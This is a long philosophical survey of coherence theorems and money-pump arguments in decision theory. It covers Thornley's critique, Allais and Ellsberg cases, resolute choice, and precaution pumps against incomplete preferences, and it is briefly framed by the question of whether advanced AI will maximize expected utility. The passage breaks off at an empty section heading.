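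Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems like these as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems stating that any agent who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

Thornley reviewed the results that people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem concern agents who satisfy certain axioms, and Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on how beliefs fit together. None of the three is about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem is about sure losses but restricts only degrees of belief. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traced the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which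 he thinks overlooks completeness and continuity. He accepted that Gustafsson argues for all the axioms, but those arguments rely on debatable principles about choice, so their conclusions are not theorems.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how an agent with incomplete preferences would escape the conclusion of Wald's theorem, and he asked for an example of such an agent behaving in a way that was incoherent but not dominated. He added that a rock never pursues a dominated strategy, but only because it has no preferences, and he suspected that Thornley's agents escaped in the same way. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an agent who prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between each of them and B. Wald's proof cannot start with this agent, because the proof plots points using a number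 for each outcome, and this agent's preferences don't provide those numbers.

Another participant thought that Thornley had only replaced completeness with other assumptions, such as the agent knowing which offers are coming and following a suitable policy. Thornley agreed, and also agreed that an agent with a single preferential gap would be very similar to an expected utility maximizer, but pointed out that an agent could have many gaps and behave quite differently.

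Part of this dispute is about what to call a "coherence theorem". *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, applies the term to any theorem on which beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way or incur a penalty. The Dutch book theorem clearly qualifies. The entry also includes results that turn one kind of consistency into a mathematical structure without involving a penalty, a category that covers the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Its statement of Wald's theorem begins with a given utility function, so Arbital and Thornley largely agree on what that theorem assumes.

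The remaining disagreement is about whether avoiding dominated strategies is enough to make someone an expected utility maximizer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asserts that anyone who cannot be viewed as maximizing expected utility follows some dominated strategy. But in a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. Neither the Dutch book theorem nor Wald's theorem proves the general claim, however the terms are defined.

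*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later response to Thornley, tries to state that claim precisely enough to test it. In its setup, a single player makes a series of choices without knowing the state of the world. She may be unable to compare some outcomes, but her preferences among the others are transitive. One strategy dominates another if it gives at least as good an outcome in every state and a better one in some state. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects her preferences.

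The conjecture is false. Suppose the hidden state is a whole number. The player can either refuse to play or name a number. If she names the hidden number, she loses; otherwise she wins. She prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing. Refusing is undominated, since any number she names could be the hidden one. But refusing does not maximize expected utility, whatever probabilities she assigns. Let g be the utility she would gain by winning and l the utility she would lose by losing, both compared with refusing. Her probabilities for the infinitely many numbers add up to at most 1, so some number has a probability smaller than g/(g + l). Naming that number has a higher expected utility than refusing, however small g is compared with l.

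The example works only if the player cannot choose at random. If she could draw a number at random from the first million, her chance of losing would be at most one in a million, whatever the hidden number was. With fixed utilities and a long enough list, in every state drawing at random would have a higher expected utility than refusing, so refusing would be dominated. Wald's theorem allows this comparison because it starts with numerical losses and random choices. The conjecture starts with only an order of outcomes, which is not enough to determine whether a tiny risk of losing is worth taking.

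One reader objected that the definition of dominance was too strict, because it lets a player turn down every bet she could lose, however good the odds. The reply was that any test ruling this out would have to say which odds are good, when the theorem was supposed to explain why she needs odds at all. According to *Let's look for coherence theorems*, the conjecture holds for games with only one turn. Naming a number is a single choice, so this can be true only if something limits the options in that turn, for example to finitely many. The case of games with a fixed maximum number of turns was left open.

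A proof of the conjecture for such games would not settle Thornley's question, because the conjecture requires only that some utility function fits the player's strategy. The woman with two job offers would pass this test whichever job she took, since some utility function ranks that job higher. Thornley asks for a utility function that represents her preferences, and no function does. To show that her preferential gap leads to dominated strategies, we would need to follow her through several choices, and Thornley thinks she could avoid such strategies with a simple rule about options she has already turned down.

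## Risk, ambiguity and keeping to a plan

Thornley's agents depart from expected utility theory because their preferences are incomplete. Theorists who build alternatives to the theory more often keep completeness and give up independence. In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov (2026) names four such alternatives, including rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, and takes the pattern as a sign that the independence axiom is too strong. Thornley replied that these two theories are poor evidence for that conclusion, because their inventors meant to describe how people choose and made no claim about how they should.

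Critics object to independence partly because it adds so much to the representation theorem. Someone who satisfies the other three axioms can already give every prospect a number that matches her ranking. Independence forces that number to be an average to which each possible outcome contributes separately. It therefore rules out caring about features of a gamble as a whole, such as whether it guarantees a decent minimum. People who violate independence can also explain their preferences better than Mr. S can. He switches between rank and salary as he goes round his cycle, whereas someone who hates to risk a sure gain has the same concern throughout.

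### Allais's gambles

Allais's gambles, which troubled Savage, are easiest to compare as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3, for the same reasons as the person who preferred a certain million to an even chance of $3 million. Yet on tickets 1 to 11, gambles 3 and 4 pay the same as gambles 1 and 2 respectively, and on the other tickets, the two gambles in each pair pay the same as each other. Under independence, payoffs that are the same for both gambles in a pair must not affect which one a person prefers.

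In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences as rational. Her theory starts from another way of writing expected utility, which takes the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain multiplied by its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then Gamble 2 gives a 99 per cent chance of gaining at least 1 unit of utility and a 10 per cent chance of gaining a second. Its expected utility is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09, so an expected utility maximizer would prefer it to the certain million, which has a utility of 1.

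Buchak replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r reflects how much the agent cares about the chance of doing better than the minimum. Suppose r(p) = p². Gamble 2 is then worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. An agent with this function has the preferences Allais described, with no change in how much she values the money.

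Buchak compares the possible results of a gamble to the people in a population. Someone who cares about equality may give extra weight to the worst-off people instead of simply adding up everyone's welfare. Similarly, an agent may give extra weight to the futures in which she does badly. The analogy is imperfect, since all the people exist but only one of the futures will happen. Still, the agent doesn't know which one when she chooses, and it is hard to see why averaging would be the only sensible response.

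### A penny to switch and a penny to switch back

In an early essay, *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky tried to show what such preferences cost, using a switch that determines which of two prizes the agent receives. The figures in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* make the arithmetic easier. Tom prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. When both chances are halved, he prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

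A trader will toss a coin. If it lands tails, Tom gets nothing. If it lands heads, he gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, B gives him a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, he prefers a certain million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so he pays another penny to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, he loses two pennies on heads and one on tails.

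If Tom has foresight, he keeps his pennies. He knows before the toss that he would move the switch back to A if the coin landed heads, so paying the first penny would gain him nothing. He refuses to pay it and ends up with a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. He would have preferred a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, but he has not paid for anything he could have kept for free.

Gustafsson answers by changing the starting point, much as the Upfront Money Pump does for cycles. The switch now starts at B, and the trader first offers to leave it there for a penny. If Tom refuses, the trader will toss the coin and, on heads, offer to move the switch to A for free.

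```
node 1 --- pay a penny ---> coin --- heads ---> 90% chance of $5M, less a penny
   |                          |
   |                          +----- tails ---> nothing, less a penny
   |
   +------ refuse --------> coin --- heads ---> node 2 --- move to A ---> $1M
                              |                    |
                              |                    +------ stay at B ---> 90% chance of $5M
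                              |
                              +----- tails ---> nothing
```

At node 2 Tom would move the switch to A, so refusing at node 1 gives him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. He prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, even if it costs a penny, so he pays. If he had refused both offers, he would have had the same 45 per cent chance for free, so he is a penny poorer whichever way the coin lands. Because paying ends the offers, the argument works even if Tom trusts his later rationality only when he has not yet made an irrational choice.

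The same approach works on Allais's original gambles, and there the first choice does not depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose that Tom has Allais's preferences and that a coin toss will give him gamble 3 on heads and gamble 2 on tails. The trader offers to go away for $1. If Tom declines, the trader will wait for the toss and then charge him $2 to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1. Tom would pay either way, so declining gives him an even chance of gamble 1 or gamble 4, less $2.

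That amounts to a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, the same as the package he started with. So at the start he is choosing whether to lose $1 or $2, and he pays the $1, although he could have kept the package without paying.

Neither pump works against someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million but is indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. The representation theorem needs a version of independence that also excludes this pattern. Gustafsson uses a small charge to turn the pattern into a reversal. If a charge of $1 is small enough, the agent still prefers a certain $999,999 to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. But a 50 per cent chance of $999,999 is worse than a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, which the agent likes exactly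 as much as the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. The agent therefore prefers the 45 per cent chance of $5 million to the 50 per cent chance of $999,999. This step relies on transitivity and a dominance principle, and Gustafsson also needs completeness to rule out violations that involve preferential gaps. His case for the full independence axiom is thus only as strong as his cases for transitivity and completeness.

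### Bets with unknown chances

Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described a violation of independence that arises when people don't know all the probabilities they face. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

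If we infer their probabilities from their bets, as Savage did, the first choice implies that they think black is less likely than red, and the second implies that they think it is more likely. No single probability for black fits both choices. Decision theorists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg sympathized with it and denied that it amounted to "throwing away utility" the way choosing a dominated strategy would.

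Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that ambiguity aversion leaves an agent open to a money pump. They imagine two propositions, H and U, where the evidence about H is clearer. The ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and also prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

Another of Ellsberg's examples makes the argument clearer. Vera knows that half the balls in a clear urn are red and half are black. She knows only that each ball in a murky urn is red or black. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Let H be the proposition that the ball from the clear urn is red, and U the proposition that the ball from the murky urn is red. There are four tickets, one for each urn and colour, and each pays $100 if its urn yields its colour. Suppose that Vera can find out whether the two balls match in colour,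 that is, whether H and U are both true or both false.

1. At the start, Vera prefers clear-red to murky-red, and clear-black to murky-black.
2. If she learns that the balls match, she will be indifferent between clear-red and murky-red, since they now win or lose together. The same is true of the two black tickets.
3. If she learns that they do not match, clear-red wins exactly when murky-black does, and murky-red wins exactly when clear-black does.
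4. Suppose that on learning this she would still prefer clear-red to murky-red. By step 3, she would then prefer murky-black to clear-black. Her original preference for clear-black would therefore disappear if the balls matched and reverse if they did not.
5. Suppose instead that she would no longer prefer clear-red to murky-red. Then her original preference for clear-red would not survive either answer.

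In both cases, Vera at first prefers ticket X to ticket Y, but knows that she will like Y at least as much as X whatever she learns. If X is clear-red and Y is murky-red, a trader can exploit her when she holds a clear-red ticket with a $1 fee attached. He offers to leave her alone if she lets him raise the fee to $2. If she refuses, he will tell her whether the balls match and then let her swap her ticket for a murky-red one with no fee.

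```
node 1 --- pay another $1 ---> clear-red, less $2
   |
   +------ refuse ---> match? --- yes ---> node 2 --- swap ---> murky-red
                         |                    |
                         |                    +------ keep ---> clear-red, less $1
                         |
                         +------- no ----> node 3 --- swap ---> murky-red

|

+------ keep ---> clear-red, less $1
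```

After either answer, Vera will like murky-red at least as much as clear-red without a fee, and therefore more than the ticket she holds, so she will swap. At node 1 she foresees this, and she prefers clear-red less $2 to murky-red if the fees are small enough. She therefore pays a dollar, in effect to avoid hearing true, free information, although she could have kept her ticket for no extra charge by refusing both offers.

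Earlier results of this kind made stronger assumptions about the agent. Elga and Gustafsson cite one by Teddy Seidenfeld that requires a strong form of backward induction, and one by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein about agents who ignore how their preferences will change. The new argument requires Vera to have foresight only at nodes she can reach without choosing irrationally. A variant of the pump works on agents with less foresight, who trade a slightly improved Y for a soured X and then trade the soured X for Y. The argument also covers people who like ambiguity, since we can exchange the labels H and U.

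The argument assumes that Vera's preferences are complete and transitive both before and after she learns the answer, that her preferences among outcomes stay fixed, and that she knows all this and what the trader will offer. It also assumes that she would pay some small sum to avoid ambiguity, so it does not apply to anyone who uses ambiguity only to break ties. Some theories treat ambiguity aversion as a kind of incompleteness, and for those Elga and Gustafsson rely on a separate argument against preferential gaps.

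The most important assumption, called Learning Elimination, is that once Vera has ruled out some possibilities, the amounts that two bets would have paid in them should make no difference to how she compares the bets. For example, if someone comparing two lottery tickets learns that the winning number is either 5 or 18, they need to know only what each ticket pays on those two numbers. Steps 2 and 4 depend on this assumption.

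Learning Elimination resembles the sure-thing principle, which people with Ellsberg's preferences violate, but does not imply it. Under the sure-thing principle, Vera should ignore states in which two bets pay the same even while those states might still be actual, whereas Learning Elimination applies only once she knows they are not actual. Buchak and several defenders of ambiguity aversion could therefore accept Learning Elimination. A more radical defender could reject it and say that the bets Vera might have won still matter to her. Tom could say something similar about the tails side of his coin.

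### Risks that did not materialize

Both pumps work only if the agent, once chance has intervened, chooses as if the other branch had never existed. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used conditions of this kind to derive independence. In Kendiukhov's presentation of the result, the first condition, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to carry out the plan she preferred at the start. The second, which Hammond called consequentialism, requires her choice at each node to depend only on what is still possible, and so amounts to Decision-Tree Separability.

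Tom prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so by separability he will take the million if the coin lands heads. By dynamic consistency, he will carry out whichever plan he prefers before the toss. He therefore cannot prefer, before the toss, the plan that gives him a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Since he does prefer it, he must violate one of the two conditions.

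In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that someone who rejects independence should also violate separability. Such a person thinks that the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts, so it would be strange for them to disregard those other parts as soon as chance had ruled them out. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

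The mother's reply seems sensible, although she then faces the same options as a mother who has not yet tossed a coin. We could also say that a treat won in a fair draw is a different outcome from a treat given out of favouritism, in which case the example need not violate independence or separability. Machina claims more broadly that risks an agent has already borne can matter to her even when the outcomes she risked did not occur.

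In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen built a general theory of resolute choice on the rejection of separability. A resolute Tom would keep to the plan he likes best at the start, which is to leave the switch at B. He would refuse to pay the penny and, if the coin landed heads, turn down the million. Vera would plan to keep her clear-red ticket whatever she learned about the balls. Neither would pay for what they already had. Elga and Gustafsson name Buchak and David Gauthier among other philosophers who appeal to resolute choice to block exploitation.

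### What happens when the coin lands heads

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems attractive only until someone explains how Tom manages to turn down the million. The simplest explanation is that he acts against his preference. But Tom's preferences are supposed to take into account everything he cares about, so if he prefers the million all things considered, refusing it seems irrational. One might answer that he refuses it as a means to the 45 per cent chance of $5 million that he wanted. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the toss, when the alternative was a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. After the toss, the alternative is a certain million, which Tom prefers to what the plan will give him.

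Adopting the plan might protect Tom by changing his preferences, so that he wants the 90 per cent chance when the coin lands heads, but this would replace the preferences he was trying to defend. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He also objects that changing one's preferences is an option missing from the tree. If we add it, we can attach a penalty large enough to make Tom reject it. Gustafsson makes the same objection to the idea that adopting a plan makes an agent unable to depart from it, which he also finds hard to believe.

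On a subtler account, Tom cares about keeping to his plans. At node 2 he chooses between a million obtained by abandoning his plan and a gamble kept by following it, and he may prefer the gamble. Gustafsson answers that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. He adds that Tom should not care for its own sake whether he has been exploited, since what he could have had at an earlier node is a sunk cost. Gustafsson also rejects a milder policy, on which an agent keeps to a plan only when she does not prefer to leave it. That policy would not help Tom, who does prefer the million, but it matters a great deal for agents with preferential gaps.

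Defenders of resolute choice have two good answers. One is that Tom need not value his plan for its own sake. He chose a 45 per cent chance of $5 million knowing that it might lead to this situation, and he still thinks it was the better gamble. If the risks he ran are part of what he cares about, as Machina suggests, taking the million would turn that gamble into one he liked less. Gustafsson must say that caring about those risks is irrational. He admits that such a restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory, which leaves agents free to care about anything. This weakens his argument, because money pumps were supposed to be a way to show faults in how preferences fit together without criticizing anyone's tastes.

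The other answer applies the standard of exploitability to separable choice itself. A resolute Tom ends up a penny richer than a separable Tom, whichever way the coin lands. If a sure loss is enough to discredit an agent's preferences, it is unclear why it should not discredit his way of choosing instead. A reader of Kendiukhov's essay objects that an agent who rejects separability also loses out, since at node 2 he turns down an option he prefers. But the resolute Tom gives up $1 million for a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so he may end up richer, whereas the separable Tom loses the penny in every case.

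Gustafsson can reply that agents who satisfy independence lose nothing by choosing separably. This is true, but an agent like Tom likewise loses nothing by choosing resolutely. The pump shows that Tom's preferences and separable choice are bad in combination, and we need some other reason to blame one of them. Gustafsson blames the preferences because he finds it odd to refuse a million dollars that one wants, while McClennen's defenders blame separable choice because they find Tom's two original choices reasonable.

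A further problem with resolute choice, raised by another of Kendiukhov's readers, is that it gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes a plan. Suppose that Tom and his twin have the same preferences, and both face a choice between a million and the 90 per cent chance. Tom reached this choice through a coin toss for which he had a plan, while his twin was simply offered it, with no earlier toss. Resolute choice implies that Tom should refuse the million and his twin should take it. Even if we accept that, it is unclear what someone should do if she has a long history of half-remembered risks and never made a plan for them. She could ask what plan she would have adopted at the start, but she would first have to decide which moment counts as the start.

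### Growth rates and Kendiukhov's case

Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove the postulate from Euclid's other axioms, until some dropped it and found consistent geometries without it. Kendiukhov thinks decision theorists should do the same with independence. Hammond's theorem shows that independence follows from dynamic consistency and separability combined, but an agent who always carries out her plans can avoid exploitation without satisfying separability.

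This part of the essay seems right, with one correction. Kendiukhov originally claimed that agents who use foresight also avoid money pumps, as Tom does when the switch starts at A. Thornley pointed out that these agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, as Tom does when the switch starts at B, and that this counts as a money pump on the usual definition. Kendiukhov accepted this and added a note that only resolute agents are immune.

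Kendiukhov's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a gambler's wealth rises by 50 per cent each time a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 per cent each time it lands tails. On average, a toss raises it by 5 per cent. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, and someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Peters recommends maximizing the long-run growth rate of wealth. This means maximizing the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, as they do here, and average wealth when they add. Kendiukhov concludes that the right way to evaluate a gamble depends on the process it belongs to, which the independence axiom forbids.

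Several readers doubted this, because an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would refuse the same coin tosses, and she satisfies independence by definition. Kendiukhov answered that the two agents differ when gains add up rather than compound, because the logarithmic agent is still averse to risk and Peters's agent is not. A reader replied that the difference is negligible for bets that are small compared with the agent's wealth, and that indifference to risk on large bets is likely to bankrupt her. If so, Peters's agent departs noticeably from expected utility theory only on large bets, where her choices look worst.

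Another objection is that following a plan does not show that an agent rejects separability. Any dynamically consistent agent follows her plans, including one who maximizes expected utility. To illustrate resolute choice, Kendiukhov needs a case in which the growth maximizer would act differently if she reconsidered halfway through, and he gives none. His appeal to updateless decision theory has a similar weakness. Under that theory, an agent chooses a policy for every possible observation in advance and does not revise it later, but as one reader remarked, she can still rank whole policies by their expected utility.

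Kendiukhov also argues that the Allais and Ellsberg preferences are rational. He says someone with a large safety net can reasonably take risks, so the shared part of two gambles should influence the choice between them. But as a reader noticed, people do the reverse in Allais's gambles, playing safe when tickets 12 to 100 pay a million and taking the risk when those tickets pay nothing. The million on those tickets also would not help anyone who drew ticket 1. Buchak's theory explains the pattern better, because gamble 1 is the only one of the four that guarantees a prize.

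For Ellsberg's urn, Kendiukhov offers a mathematical argument. If a gambler bets a fraction f of her wealth at even odds, and her chance of winning is p, her growth rate is

g(p) = p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f).

He says that g is a concave function of p, so the average growth rate over all possible mixtures in the urn is lower than the growth rate at the average mixture. But for any fixed f, g is linear in p, so the two rates are equal. For example, if p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average growth rate is the same as when p is known to be ½. He adds that a gambler who does not know p cannot choose the best f. That is a reason to value information about the urn, but it does not make the unknown urn worse than one with a known chance of ½, since she can bet the same amount on both and expect the same growth.

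Thornley also complained that the essay did not address Gustafsson's dilemma, which is that a resolute agent must either act against her preferences or change them. Kendiukhov replied that his agent does neither, because her preference was always about the whole course of events. This is the best reply available to him, but it doesn't depend on growth rates. Tom could say the same about his coin toss, and he too would have to explain why a branch that chance has already ruled out should still affect what he wants.

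### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose that an agent looks ahead and will pay at least a little for what she prefers. Three claims about her are each attractive:

- She can rationally reverse a preference between two prospects when someone mixes each with the same chance of a third.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach.
- Rational preferences never force her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

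Tom's coin toss shows that at least one of these claims is false. Gustafsson rejects the first and McClennen rejects the second.

One could instead reject the third and accept, with Rabinowicz, that perfectly rational preferences can sometimes cost an agent money. On that view, Tom loses his penny because of a reasonable attitude to risk. This is easier to accept for Tom than for Mr. S, since the dean could get Mr. S to pay more than a million dollars at the start. The most Tom would pay in his tree is the amount that would make a 45 per cent chance of $5 million no better to him than a 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

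The table shows how independence and separability combine, assuming that the agent satisfies the other axioms.

| | Accepts separability | Rejects separability |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies independence | Can avoid exploitation by looking ahead | Can avoid exploitation, but in finite trees gains nothing from resolute choice |
| Reverses preferences as Tom does | Exploitable | Can avoid exploitation by keeping to a plan |

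If an agent satisfies independence, the plan she likes best at the start of a finite decision tree is also one she will want to carry out at every later node, so she gains nothing from resolute choice. Ruth is an exception because her offers never end.

Vera's case has the same structure, with Learning Elimination as an additional premise. She can remain averse to ambiguity without losing her dollar if she is willing to hold on to a ticket she no longer prefers. An argument from exploitability can therefore establish independence only for people who already accept separability, and those who find Allais's choices reasonable have some reason to doubt separability.

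## Incomplete preferences

Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for both transitivity and independence. If rational people can have preferential gaps, much of his case for expected utility theory loses its support. Completeness is also especially difficult for money-pump arguments to establish. Mr. S pays the dean because he prefers paying to what he would otherwise end up with. Someone with a gap between two options has no such preference, so she can make the trades that lead to a loss, but she can also refuse them.

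### Options too different to rank

Irene, the woman with two job offers, can take job A near her parents or job B abroad. She prefers neither job to the other, and an extra $50 a year for B would not change that, so defenders of preference gaps infer that she is not indifferent between them either.

As Gustafsson notes, Joseph Raz treated this kind of insensitivity as the mark of incommensurable values. John Broome's definition of equal goodness leads to a similar result, since it requires that anything better or worse than one of two equally good things also be better or worse than the other. The job abroad with an extra $50 is better than the job abroad. If it is not also better than the job at home, the two original jobs are not equally good.

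The inference needs some assumptions about rational preference. If Irene's preferences had to be complete, the same pattern would make them intransitive, because she would be indifferent between A and B, and between A and B with an extra $50, yet prefer B with the extra $50 to B alone. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such patterns show that preferences are incomplete. They conclude that the patterns need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are a problem only if the preferences are complete.

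Preferences can have gaps in both major and minor choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country. In Robert Aumann's 1962 example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There may be no exact probability at which her preference switches, only a range in which she prefers neither. The method that gave Ruth's mug a utility of 0.6 would then not give the cocoa a single utility. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and that he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

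Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, so people can have complete preferences without having thought about every possible pair. He points out that a calculator can likewise add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Irene violates completeness because she has compared the jobs and still does not rank them.

### Two trades and a way out

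In 1997, Ruth Chang described the simplest money pump for gaps, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. Irene holds a contract for the job at home. A recruiter offers to swap it for the job abroad. If she accepts, he will offer to swap it back for a $50 fee. She knows about both offers from the start.

```
node 1 --- take B ---> node 2 --- pay to swap back ---> A⁻
   |                      |
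   |                      +------ keep B -------------> B
   |
   +------ keep A ------------------------------------> A
```

At node 2, Irene has no preference between the job abroad and the job at home minus $50, so neither choice is irrational. At node 1, she has no preference between the job at home and the job abroad, so trading the first for the second seems reasonable too. If she makes both trades, she has paid $50 for a job she could have kept for free.

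But she can keep A at node 1 or B at node 2 without acting against any preference. The recruiter also has little reason to offer these swaps, because he may only exchange one contract for another.

Peter Hammond described a second pump in 1988, in which Irene first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between A⁻ and B, the other to a choice between B⁻ and A. Whichever branch she takes, she may end up paying for a job that was free on the other branch. But each branch also includes a job with no fee, and she can choose that one.

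### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson thinks that Irene must nevertheless have made a mistake if she makes both of Chang's trades. He argues as follows.

1. Taking B and then A⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices, because Irene knowingly ends up with a worse version of something she could have kept.
2. If her preferences and beliefs are rational but a sequence of her choices is not, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
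3. The choice at node 2 is not irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, only A⁻ and B matter there, and she prefers neither.
4. The choice at node 1 is therefore irrational if she goes on to take A⁻.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. The choice at node 1 is therefore irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

This gives Irene a precautionary rule that she should not give up X for a later choice between X⁻ and Y unless she prefers Y to X⁻. The rule protects her from Chang's pump, since she keeps the job at home. But it also lets Gustafsson construct a pump in which she has to pay.

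In his Precaution Money Pump, Irene again starts with A. The recruiter first offers to leave her alone for $50. If she refuses, he asks for $100. If she refuses again, he offers her the job abroad for free, and if she refuses that, he offers it for $50. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

```
node 1 -- refuse --> node 2 -- refuse --> node 3 -- refuse --> node 4 -- refuse --> A
   |                    |                    |                    |
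   |                    |                    |                    +-- pay for B --> B⁻
   |                    |                    |
   |                    |                    +-- take B --------------------------> B
   |                    |
   |                    +-- pay $100 to keep A -----------------------------------> A⁼
   |
   +-- pay $50 to keep A ---------------------------------------------------------> A⁻
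```

Irene's gap has to persist when these fees are added to either side, so that she has no preference between A⁼ and B or between A and B⁻. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap persists after some small loss on one side, it also persists after some small loss on the other, because whatever makes the comparison hard should affect both sides. He considers one possible exception, a gap between existing and never existing, since there may be no slightly worse way of never existing. He sets it aside because no one could face never existing as an outcome in a decision.

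We can now work backwards from the last offer.

| Node | What Irene is choosing between | Assumption | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B⁻ and A | Separability: only these two jobs matter, and she prefers neither | Could be either |
| 3 | B, and a later choice between B⁻ and A | Precaution: she does not prefer A to B⁻ | Takes B |
| 2 | A⁼ and B | Backward induction: refusing leads to B, and she prefers neither | Could be either |
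| 1 | A⁻, and a later choice between A⁼ and B | Precaution: she does not prefer B to A⁼ | Pays $50 |

At node 3, refusing could leave Irene with B⁻, which is worse than the B on offer, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to B. At node 1, refusing could leave her with A⁼, which is worse than A⁻, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to A⁻. She therefore pays $50 for a contract she could have kept by refusing four times.

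As with Mr. S, Gustafsson need not assume that Irene would stay rational after a mistake. If she could refuse the first three offers without irrationality, she would still be rational at node 4 and might choose either job there, so by precaution, refusing at node 3 would be irrational after all. If she could refuse only the first two, she would take B at node 3. That would leave her free to choose either way at node 2, so by precaution, refusing at node 1 would be irrational. If she could refuse only the first, she would have to pay $100 at node 2, and since she would rather pay $50, refusing at node 1 would again be irrational. Each supposition leads to a contradiction, so she must accept the first offer. If her gap is robust enough, the recruiter can add earlier rounds at higher prices and take a large sum.

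### Doubts about precaution

There seems to be nothing wrong with Irene refusing all four offers. She would keep A, and no refusal would go against any of her preferences. Under Precaution, she should pay $50 to keep herself from later choosing to pay $100, even though she is free not to pay the $100.

The advice looks even stranger if she always settles such cases by keeping what she has, and is therefore certain that she would keep B at node 2 of Chang's pump. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs, so her certainty doesn't weaken it. Anyone who claims that her habit would make it irrational to take A⁻ has rejected Decision-Tree Separability.

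Rabinowicz gave a reason to doubt the second step, which traces an irrational sequence to an irrational choice. He represents someone with a gap as undecided between several complete rankings. Suppose Irene is undecided between two:

- B ≻ A ≻ A⁻
- A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B

Trading A for B improves her position on the first ranking, and trading B for A⁻ improves it on the second. Each trade is therefore defensible, but together they leave her with A⁻ instead of A, which is worse on both rankings.

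Gustafsson objects that this works only if she ignores the second offer when she considers the first. Rabinowicz suggested adding that she is wrongly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson answers that if only the whole sequence is irrational, nothing guides her away from completing it at any moment.

This answer seems too weak to support the second step, because it shows only that a ban on sequences would be of little practical use to Irene, not that one of her choices was irrational. If she had good reason to expect that she would keep B, taking it was no more foolish than leaving an umbrella at home after a good forecast. We could then say that she predicted her own behaviour wrongly, and that neither choice was irrational.

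### Remembering what one turned down

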